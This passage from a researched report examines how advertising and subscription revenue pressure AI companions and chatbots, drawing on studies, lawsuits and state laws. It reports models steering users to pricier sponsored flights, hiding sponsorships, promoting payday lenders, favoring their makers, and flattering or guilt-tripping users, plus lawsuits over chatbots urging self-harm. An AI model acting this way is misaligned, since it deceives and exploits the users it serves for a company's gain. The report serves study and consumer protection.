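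Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Even a labelled ad may reach the user without its label, because the tool sends its results to the agent's model, which writes the answer and can omit the word "sponsored".

Characters in companion apps already help sell the app's own subscriptions and virtual goods, as Replika's avatar does when it responds warmly to a purchase. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether other companies also pay an app for its characters' recommendations, because app-store estimates do not cover such payments and an unlabelled recommendation looks like any other line of dialogue.

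### How an auction could place an ad in a reply

Some researchers have proposed letting advertisers bid while the model is writing, for influence over the next word or passage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, object that this is slow, can expose users' private messages to advertisers, and lets the model invent claims about products. Their own method works on a finished answer:

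1. Advertisers submit ready-made ads, which the platform can screen for false claims. They bid on "genres" such as hotels or electronics, and never see the conversation.
2. The chatbot writes its complete answer without any ads.
3. Software treats the gaps between passages as possible slots. A second language model rates how well each genre fits each gap, and the software converts the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1.
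4. For each ad and gap, the software multiplies the advertiser's bids by these numbers and adds up the results. It then picks the arrangement with the highest total.
5. Each winner pays the value that the other advertisers lose because of its presence.

In the paper's example, a user asks for travel advice. Suppose a travel agency bids 3 on hotels and 3 on airlines. Both genres fit the opening of the answer perfectly, so its ad is worth 3 + 3 = 6 there. An electronics shop bids 20, but its genre fits so badly that its ad is worth only 5. The agency wins the slot and pays 5, the value the shop would have received.

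Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. Its appeal is that an advertiser can do no better than to bid what the slot is worth to it. Here that is only approximately true, because genres are crude and the fit ratings are imperfect. The best models' ratings correlated at about 0.66 with the average ratings of 36 people. An ordinary laptop ran a simulated auction with 100,000 advertisers in 1.25 seconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

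The method is meant to maximize "social welfare", which Xu and colleagues define as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform, excluding the user's. If the travel agency gains 6 from its ad and the reader loses 10 by booking a worse hotel, the auction still counts the placement as the best available. Xu and colleagues do consider users in other ways. Their method leaves every sentence of the original answer intact and allows a clear label on each ad. They also warn that a platform paid for views or clicks may encourage longer conversations and so distort the "organic" answer.

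### What models do when a sponsor pays

Wu and colleagues tested how models behave when the company that runs a chatbot wants one thing and the user needs another. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and on US advertising policy to identify seven ways in which a chatbot could favor the company:

- recommending an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one
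- interrupting a purchase from another seller to suggest the sponsor
- using lies or flowery language to promote the sponsor
- not disclosing the sponsorship
- hiding a drawback of the sponsored product, such as its price
- recommending a paid service for a task the chatbot could do itself
- recommending a service likely to harm the user.

Most of the tests used an invented flight-booking service. The system prompt asked the model to prioritize certain airlines, whose tickets earned the company a commission, but left the decision to the model. The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, running 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not affect the results.

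In the first experiment, the user asked for a recommendation, and the model chose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In the second, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. The table shows results averaged over user types and reasoning settings.

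| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Did not disclose the sponsorship when it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 98% |

(The paper's text gives lower figures for how often Claude brought up the sponsored flight than its table does.)

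The researchers detected no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stopovers. A company that checked only for lies would have passed all of these models, just as it would have passed the message that used Ana's bad nights to sell her a discount. On average, the models hid the price 21% of the time, mostly because of the weaker models, but failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time. Of the models in the table, Claude recommended the expensive flight least often, and it almost never described a sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted. Yet it was also the least likely to disclose who was paying. A model that recommends sponsored products less often is evidently not always more open about the sponsorship, so a developer would have to train and test for both behaviors.

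In the last experiments, the sponsor offered something the user did not need or should avoid. When a user asked for help with a math problem, every model solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsored study service in 47% of its answers, and the GPT-5 models never did. In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders if doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders make short, very expensive loans. Even with this instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them at most 1% of the time, while the other nine models in this test did so at least 60% of the time.

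#### What changed the results

On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Reasoning before answering widened this gap by making models more willing to recommend the expensive flight to richer users. Treating the two groups differently is partly defensible, since a high price hurts a rich person less. But the user had not asked for a more expensive flight, and the two flights were otherwise equivalent.

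Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the commission, then fitted the models' choices to this formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The cheaper flight costs c₁, the sponsored flight costs c₂, the user has wealth w, and the company receives a share r of the sponsored fare. The term α measures the model's general leaning toward the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission. If the flights cost $500 and $900, the middle fraction is −0.4 for someone with $1,000 and only −0.002 for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β would recommend the sponsored flight less often to the poorer user.

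Most models generally favored the sponsor strongly and gave some weight to saving the user money, but raising the commission from 1% to 20% did not reliably make them push the sponsored flight harder. That may be because many already recommended it so often that there was little room for an increase. Some models also ignored what the user could afford. When the user had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time.

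Rewording the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference. Telling models whose interests to serve did affect most of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when told to consider only the customer. So a company has to test whether adding "put the user first" to a system prompt works.

*Just Ask for a Table* partly repeated the study and found that a user could defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a short prompt asking for a table. The prompt is useful for booking a flight, but Ana is less likely to use it when Leo suggests a pillow during a conversation about her insomnia.

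#### Is this only obedience?

The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the test shows only that models follow instructions, that the users never asked about sponsorship, and that the lowest price is not always the best choice. The objection is right about the limits of the evidence, since the experiment used invented sponsorships and does not show that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok steers real customers.

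The results are not reassuring even if the models were only following instructions, because a company that wanted to sell recommendations could write much the same instruction, and Ana would not see it. Obedience also doesn't explain why models given the same prompt behaved so differently. A customer who doesn't know that a sponsor exists has no reason to ask for disclosure.

The test covered one simple method, adding a line to a system prompt. A company could also train a model on sales, which might produce subtler steering. In El and Zou's experiment, models trained to win customers became slightly more deceptive, so training on sales deserves separate testing.

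### When the company's own reputation is the product

A chatbot can favor a commercial interest even when no outside sponsor pays and the prompt doesn't tell it to. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked for comments in 25 ways, scored how favorable the answers were, and tested whether each company's models responded more favorably to stories about their own maker than to stories about other companies.

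They found strong evidence of this for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect for xAI was a modest 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned everyone else. A user would be unlikely to notice an effect of that size in a single conversation.

One example comes close to a sales pitch. Finke and Casper showed Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and asked how they should change their own dealings with the company. Claude's advice included "Keep your subscription." They picked this answer because it was unusually favorable to Anthropic, so it is not typical. The advice may be sound, but it resembles Leo's recommendation of the yearly plan to Ana, even though nobody had told Claude to sell anything.

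The cause of this partiality is unknown. Finke and Casper consider that developers may have designed it deliberately, that it may be a side effect of their choices, or that it may come from a goal that emerged in the model without anyone wanting it. Revenue pressure alone does not explain the pattern well, since Google and Meta depend heavily on advertising and their models showed no such partiality. Results also vary with the test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3% higher when replying to a post that tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favor OpenAI, and Gemini's answers shifted against Google.

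### What do users notice?

Ads can be hard to recognize when a model is told to work them subtly into its answers, according to research by Zelch and others cited by Xu and colleagues. The quality of the answer may also offer few clues. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Ads that Talk Back* that prompting a model to serve ads lowered its performance by only about 2% on some standard tests. A user who expects a sponsored answer to be noticeably worse could easily miss one.

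In April 2025, Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in China, of whom 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. Many worried about hidden influence. The sample was small and highly educated, and people may react differently to a real ad than to an imagined one.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people would prefer an ad to appear. They took 258 conversations and placed the same short ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. Readers compared pairs of versions for qualities such as smoothness, helpfulness and trustworthiness. They made 18,576 judgments, half about ads marked as sponsored and half about unmarked ads.

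Readers tended to dislike positions where the ad was easiest to notice. When the ad was labeled, their preference shifted toward the end of the answer. This leaves a company with an uncomfortable choice, because users want labeled ads where fewer people may see them but more easily tolerate an ad inside the answer when the label is hidden. The study does not measure whether readers would have noticed an unmarked ad on their own, because the questions told them one was there.

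Ai and colleagues also had eight leading models make the same comparisons. Even the most consistent models changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two versions swapped places. A company that used a model to check whether its ads bothered people could therefore get a misleading answer.

### Would hidden persuasion work?

An ad that goes unnoticed does not necessarily change what someone buys. The best long-term evidence on hidden persuasion by chatbots comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade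 them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force people into a conversation about policy. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the striking effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

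This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can easily change people's minds without their noticing, but it doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion. The open conversation was about the policy, while in the hidden version the chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up. A fair test of secrecy would use the same arguments equally often, with and without a warning.

The result may not carry over to shopping. People rarely ask a chatbot to change their politics, but they often ask what to buy, and then the sponsor's message arrives just before a decision. The experiment also tried to change opinions that people already held, whereas Ana probably has no opinion about pillows, so Leo only has to supply one. He can also choose which products she hears about.

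Small effects are also worth more in commerce. Suppose a million people a month ask an app what to buy, and hidden sponsorship changes one purchase in a hundred. At a commission of $5 each, those 10,000 sales bring in $50,000 a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But giving to a well-known charity after a persuasive conversation is different from buying a pillow that a companion mentioned in passing. A better test of sponsored recommendations would randomly vary which of two similar products a chatbot recommends to real shoppers and record what they buy, what they pay and whether they return it.

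### Does a label solve the problem?

A label such as "Sponsored" lets Ana know that money is involved, which she has a right to know, but it may not change how much the recommendation affects her. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about nine points even among participants warned that it would try to persuade them, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. The chatbot worked far less well when it had to argue without facts, so the warning may have made little difference because the evidence was good. A label might do more against a line like "I think it was made for you," which contains no evidence.

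People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening, with an AI that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it. Knowing that the speaker is a machine is therefore not much protection against persuasion by itself.

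The label's design matters too. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents that earn commissions, criticizes the short notice that companies attach to every message, because the notice stays the same while the wording of the recommendation steers the traveler. The usual A/B tests don't reveal this steering, because a booking counts as a success whether the trip suited the traveler or merely paid a higher commission.

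Pouryousef and colleagues propose labeling each paid item with the advertiser's name, the commercial relationship and the reason for showing it. The app would display the label itself rather than rely on the model to repeat it. An honest label on Leo's message might read, "Moonrest pays us $6 if you buy this. Leo suggested it because you said you can't sleep." That would give Ana most of what she needs to judge whether the message should influence her. It would also reveal that the company had used something she told Leo in confidence, which may be why a company would prefer just "Sponsored".

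Even with the full label, Leo poses a problem that a travel website does not. Ana trusts him because he listens to her, not because of his record in choosing pillows, and the sponsor is paying to use that trust. When Leo says that a product made him think of her, his words conflict with the label, and she has to decide which to believe. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard of the Open Markets Institute says policymakers can either make sure that AI agents work for users or make sure that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation. The second is harder with a companion like Leo, whose whole manner suggests that he is on Ana's side.

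Commissions are not always harmful. A hairdresser who sells shampoo may give good advice about it, and Ana might be glad to have Leo find her a pillow if she asked him to. If Leo's company earned the same commission on every pillow, it would have no reason to favor one brand. But it would still earn nothing when the best advice was to keep the old pillow and drink less coffee.

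## What have regulators and courts established about these business practices?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled that an AI companion's revenue model made the chatbot deceptive or manipulative. A US regulator has asked companies about such a link, and several lawsuits allege one. The firmest finding against a companion app so far came from Italy, which fined Replika's maker over privacy and children's access.

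How much a legal action proves depends on how far it has gone. An inquiry shows only that a regulator wants information. A complaint gives one side's account, which a judge assumes is true when deciding early on whether to let the case proceed. A settlement ends a dispute by agreement, usually without a decision on who was right. A finding means an authority has weighed the evidence and reached a decision, which the company can usually appeal.

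| Action | Stage in early December 2026 | Is the way of making money at issue? |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission's orders to seven companies | Inquiry | Yes, in one of the questions |
| Advocacy groups' complaint about Replika | Allegation | Yes, in how it sells subscriptions |
| Italy's case against Replika's maker | Finding and €5 million fine | No, only privacy and age checks |
| Commission's case against Match Group, a dating company | Settlement and court order | Yes, in how it sold and cancelled subscriptions |
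| Kentucky's suit against Character.AI | Allegation | Partly, alongside child safety and privacy |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Allegation | Partly, through claims about engagement |
| 40 attorneys general in Character.AI's bankruptcy | Potential violations | Only in the sale of users' data |
| Families' suits against Character.AI and Google | Settled | Mainly child safety |
| A mother's suit over PolyBuzz | Allegation | Mainly child safety |

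### Inquiries and warnings

The Federal Trade Commission enforces US federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone.

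The Commission asked how the companies make money from user engagement. It also asked how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations. Its announcement was mainly about children and teenagers, but the question about money matters for users of any age. Full answers could reveal which figures managers look at when choosing between versions of a model, which outsiders rarely learn. But the orders did not go to Luka, Chai or the makers of PolyBuzz and Talkie, so they will reveal little about the companies that depend most on selling companionship.

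The Commission does not seem to have published any results yet. Such studies can take years. The Commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff report came out in September 2024.

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their own states, have sent the industry two warnings. In August 2025, they told AI companies that they owed children a legal duty as "the entities benefitting from children's engagement with your products", according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. In December, 42 of them wrote to 13 businesses, including OpenAI, Meta, Chai and Nomi, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. They class "manipulating users to increase retention" as a dark pattern in the copy of the letter published by the Iowa Attorney General. Their legal argument therefore covers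 retention, the main concern of any subscription business. But the letters have no legal force, so companies can ignore them until somebody sues.

Since August 2025, Texas has been investigating whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio misled children by presenting chatbots as mental health services, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*.

### Replika's upgrade prompts

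In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, sent the Federal Trade Commission a 67-page complaint about Luka, which makes Replika. It was the most direct challenge to a companion app's sales methods. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists deceptive marketing, faked testimonials and manipulative sales tactics among the complaint's allegations. The groups alleged that Replika's characters sent users blurred "romantic" images that led to a subscription offer when tapped, and that the app timed its upgrade prompts for emotionally or sexually charged moments in a conversation.

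If this is true, it is close to what we would expect from a revenue model that depends on upgrades. Suppose Ana tells Leo that she feels unattractive, and he replies with a blurred picture "just for you". She has to pay to see it, when refusing feels most like rejecting him.

The timing could have a more ordinary explanation. Luka sold romance as a paid feature, so users would meet the paywall when a conversation turned romantic. An investigator could separate the two explanations by checking whether prompts also became more frequent after sad or anxious messages that did not involve a paid feature. They could check this much faster with Luka's software and sales records than with users' screenshots.

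Anyone can send the Commission a complaint, and the Commission does not have to act on it. It has not announced any action against Luka in response. In a later audit, Rauh and colleagues found Replika's avatar in the background of the app's subscription screens, which supports the general charge that the app uses the character to sell. They did not test whether the app timed its prompts to users' emotions.

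### Italy's fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has made a formal finding against Luka under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It ordered the company in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data and fined it €5 million (about $5.6 million) in the spring of 2025.

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis, such as the user's consent or the need to carry out a contract, for each use it makes of personal data. The Garante found that in early 2023 Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its use of users' data. It also found the privacy notice inadequate. Luka said it excluded minors, but it had no means of checking ages, and the checks it added later were still deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka handled personal data when developing and training its model.

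The ruling on the privacy notice is relevant to one of the duties of honesty, because Ana can't know whose interests Leo serves unless the company tells her what it does with what she confides. But the Garante did not rule on Replika's prices, its sales prompts or its claim to care about users. A company could meet all these legal requirements and still offer Ana an upgrade whenever she was upset.

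The fine equals the price of about 80,000 one-year Replika subscriptions at $70 each. It gives the company a reason to fix its age checks and privacy notice, but no particular reason to change how it sells Replika.

### The Match Group case

The best example of a regulator challenging a sales message to lonely people is the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 lawsuit against Match Group over its dating website, Match.com. People could create a profile for free but had to subscribe to read the messages they received. Match sent them emails saying that someone was interested in them. The Commission alleged that many of these emails were prompted by messages from accounts Match had already flagged as probable fraud, and that Match held back messages from the same accounts when the recipient was a paying subscriber.

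The Commission counted 499,691 people who, between June 2016 and May 2018, subscribed within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement about a fraudulent message. Match denied wrongdoing and accused the Commission of misrepresenting internal emails and using data selectively. Some of those people might have subscribed anyway, so the figure does not measure how many sales the messages caused. Investigators could use company records in the same way to count how many Replika users subscribed within minutes of receiving a blurred picture.

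In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million and accept a permanent court order. The company must clearly explain the conditions of its guarantees, provide a simple way to cancel, and stop punishing customers who dispute a charge.

However, the order did not decide whether the messages were illegal, because a federal judge had dismissed the claims about them in 2022 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The scammers had written the messages, and Match had notified users about them. The settlement resolved the remaining claims, which concerned guarantees, billing disputes and cancellation.

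A companion app would have more trouble using that defense, because the company's own model writes Leo's messages. Kentucky makes this argument in its suit against Character.AI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots. A company might still reply that users share responsibility, since they write the descriptions of many characters on Character.AI.

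In 2024 the Commission and the Los Angeles District Attorney accused NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app, of writing fake messages itself and sending them to users as if they came from people the users knew. NGL then sold those users a subscription that was supposed to reveal the sender. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. This too was a settlement, but it suggests that the Commission would not need a new law to challenge a fake personal message that sells a subscription. Leo's case is harder because his users know that he is a chatbot.

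### What Kentucky alleges against Character.AI

On January 8, 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Pennsylvania followed with a suit in May. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, says tens of thousands of Kentuckians use Character.AI, including thousands under 18, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

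Most of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about children's safety. The state alleges that chatbots encouraged self-harm, drew minors into sexual conversations and posed as therapists while the company promised to put safety first. But some claims concern honesty toward users of any age. Kentucky argues that the chatbots assured people they were real, contradicting the company's in-chat disclaimer. In this report's terms, that would breach the product's duty to tell the truth about itself.

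Three parts of Kentucky's case concern the company's revenue model. The state alleges that the company designed characters "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing" and analyzed children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and generate subscription revenue. It also claims unjust enrichment, under a legal rule against keeping money gained wrongfully. The state argues that users gave the company their fees, their private data and "a monetizable audience", and it wants the company to hand over the proceeds.

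The public evidence of harmful conversations is much stronger than the evidence of a revenue motive. The complaint describes the $9.99 subscription and its extra features, and notes that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, had paid for it. It does not publicly show that training on emotional disclosures brought in more subscribers, or that a manager chose a more harmful model because it made more money.

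Such evidence may exist. In a motion filed with the complaint, the state said that some of its facts came from documents the company had produced and marked confidential. The state blacked out these passages in the public copy, including several next to claims about the number of users of each age and how addictive young people found the service. On October 7, 2026, Kentucky filed the full text. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes cruel and dangerous replies from 2025 that appear in the full text, but no internal discussion of engagement, retention or revenue. Horwitz adds that the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

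Those replies seem to fit better with another of Kentucky's arguments, that the company put speed and growth ahead of safeguards. In one exchange, a chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and advised them to starve, which a model tuned to please customers seems unlikely to do. Kentucky quotes one founder, Noam Shazeer, describing a plan to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". Commercial pressure can harm users in this way even when no one trains a chatbot to manipulate them, because the company spends its time and money on things other than safeguards.

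Character.AI says it prioritizes its users' safety. It has added resources for people in crisis and announced in October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18. Kentucky replies that children can get around the restriction with a false birthdate. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behavior in October 2026 and could not. That is mildly reassuring about the current product, but one reporter's test would easily miss a rare failure, and the lawsuit is about conversations from the year before. Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, told Reuters it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

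Kentucky is asking for $2,000 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, so the total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each of 5,000 underage users, the penalty would be $10 million, or about two months of the company's revenue at its August 2026 rate. The total could be far higher if the court counted every harmful message, and would be trivial if it counted only a few misleading public statements.

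### What the states allege against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in the eight new suits as false promises of safety. The states cite violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, delusions the chatbot encouraged, and the collection of children's data.

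They also cite the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models, and the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. This is the closest any state case comes to the central question about revenue and honesty. But here too the evidence supports a broader case about safety, and Bernard and Hendrix's summary does not mention any claim that a particular price or advertisement was unlawful.

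The states behind the eight lawsuits coordinated their filings, share the same lawyers and use large identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. But up to nine state courts, including Florida's, may now consider similar claims under different laws, and one judge could throw out the argument about engagement while another sends it to a jury.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and reportedly brought them back more often, supports part of the states' argument but does not establish that OpenAI set out to make people dependent. The company withdrew the update within days and says it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

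The states would be in a stronger position if they obtained the results of OpenAI's tests comparing candidate models. A US lawsuit that survives the first motions enters discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If the documents showed that managers knew one version encouraged dependence and chose it because it retained users, they would be strong evidence for the allegation. They would help OpenAI just as much if they showed that managers rejected such versions.

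### The bankruptcy and the value of users' secrets

Character.AI's bankruptcy has brought many of the states that were investigating it into a single court. Two days after the company filed for Chapter 11, 40 attorneys general, including those of Kentucky and Pennsylvania, gave notice that they would take part in the case. The states' investigation had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states reserved their rights and did not ask the bankruptcy judge to decide whether the company had broken the law.

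The states object mainly to a sale of users' conversations without protections. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an early $10 million bid for a package that included the app and its chat histories. The deal depended on transferring the records without asking users again. A higher bid has since won the auction, but the early offer shows that what people confide in a companion can become an asset for creditors, whichever revenue model the company used. If Leo's company failed, it might sell what Ana told him about her loneliness to a business she had never heard of.

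The attorneys general also warn that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors' access, because Character.AI adopted them voluntarily. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) repeats the allegations that chatbots posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide content from their parents. The judge can attach conditions to the sale without deciding whether these allegations are true.

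Bankruptcy also makes a court less likely to reach a verdict on how the company made its money. Chapter 11 automatically pauses most private lawsuits. States can generally continue cases that enforce consumer law, but they have to claim any money through the bankruptcy alongside other creditors. A state may prefer binding rules for the buyer to a long trial against a company with few assets left.

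### Families' lawsuits

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled the suit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought in 2024 over his death. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and encouraged him to kill himself. The companies settled four other families' cases at about the same time. The Kentucky complaint lists five earlier suits by families, two over deaths and the others over self-harm or sexual messages to minors, so Mills seems to be wrong in describing all five settled cases as wrongful-death suits.

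The companies did not publish the terms of the settlements, which don't establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial over a child's death would damage its reputation whatever the verdict. The settlements also ended the families' chance to present evidence about engagement and design at a public trial.

In May 2025, before the Setzer case settled, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let the mother argue that Character.AI was a defective product. The companies could have contested both points again if the case had gone to trial.

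In the first week of December 2026, a California mother sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of PolyBuzz, the app that gave the highest share of manipulative replies in the 2025 audit of farewells. She alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app and that a chatbot engaged the girl in sexual conversation, even though the girl had indicated that she was under 13. The claims include negligence, product liability and violation of California's new chatbot law, according to Barmann (2026), in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*. Neither company had commented by December 4.

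The mother's lawyer accuses technology companies of "prioritizing engagement and ad revenue over child safety". The case may not depend on this claim about their motives. If the mother proves that the companies carelessly let a child into a sexual chat, she could win without showing that anyone profited from it.

### What no court has decided

No US court seems to have decided whether it is illegal for an AI companion to make an adult feel guilty for leaving or to use affection to sell. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

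If a regulator challenged Leo's earlier hint to Ana that he was cold and that the shop had a $5 scarf, the company would say that no reasonable person believes a chatbot feels the cold. The regulator could answer that the company spent months encouraging Ana to treat Leo as a person, so the court should ask how someone in her position would understand him. On unfairness, the company would point out that she could say no, and the regulator would reply that the message works because her attachment makes refusing difficult. Five dollars is a small loss, but small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury.

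A farewell that keeps Ana talking for another minute would be harder to challenge, since she loses time but perhaps no money. A regulator would have a stronger case under metered pricing, where it could point to the messages she bought after trying to leave.

Courts have also not decided whether training a model on engagement can make it a defective product. Families and states have argued that a chatbot's design caused harm, but a jury would need to know what the company could have done instead. The best evidence would be tests comparing two versions of a model, one trained on engagement and one not, and the companies hold most of that evidence.

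Even if a state proved deception, the court would have to decide how much of the company's revenue came from it. In the earlier example, the flattering Leo kept only 20 more subscribers out of 1,000 than the honest one after a month. At a margin of $8 each, the company made $7,360 from everyone who stayed, but only $160 of that came from flattery. By the sixth month the flattering version had fallen behind, so a court that measured only the extra profit might find none to take away, even though users had received bad advice. Kentucky's demand for the company's gains raises this question, which no judge has yet answered for a chatbot.

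## Which laws and business choices weaken the pressure?

A remedy weakens the commercial pressure on an AI companion if it reduces what the company earns from dishonest behavior. Many remedies only inform the user. In the earlier estimate, a goodbye that played on Ana's curiosity earned a company that charged her by the message an extra $0.81 a month. A notice that Leo is an AI doesn't reduce that income unless it makes Ana log off sooner, while a fine or a spending cap can remove it even if she never reads the notice.

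US states have passed most of the laws written for AI companions.

| Law | Main duty | In force | Who can enforce it | Revenue it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation rule | Avoid manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | February 2, 2025 | National authorities | Any, if the harm is significant |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Label advertisements and don't target them using what the user says | May 7, 2025 | State consumer agency | Advertising and product placement |
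| New York, 2025 law | Tell users that the companion is not human | November 5, 2025 | Attorney general | None directly |
| California SB 243 | Tell known minors, and adults who could otherwise be misled, that the companion is an AI | January 1, 2026 | Injured users | None directly |
| Connecticut SB 5, subscriptions | Disclose limits on paid AI services | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general | Flat subscriptions |
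| Connecticut SB 5, minors | Prevent guilt at goodbye, excessive praise and relationship-based sales | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Metered pricing, and anything that grows with use |
| Washington HB 2225 | Avoid manipulative engagement techniques with minors | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general and injured users | The same |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Avoid manipulative engagement techniques with minors | January 1, 2027 | Injured users | The same |
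| New York, 2026 law | Keep flattery, emotional appeals and simulated feelings from minors | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Anything that depends on attachment |
| California SB 1119 | Limit minors' time, advertisements and relationship-based sales | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Advertising and metered pricing |

### Does it help to tell Ana that Leo is a machine?

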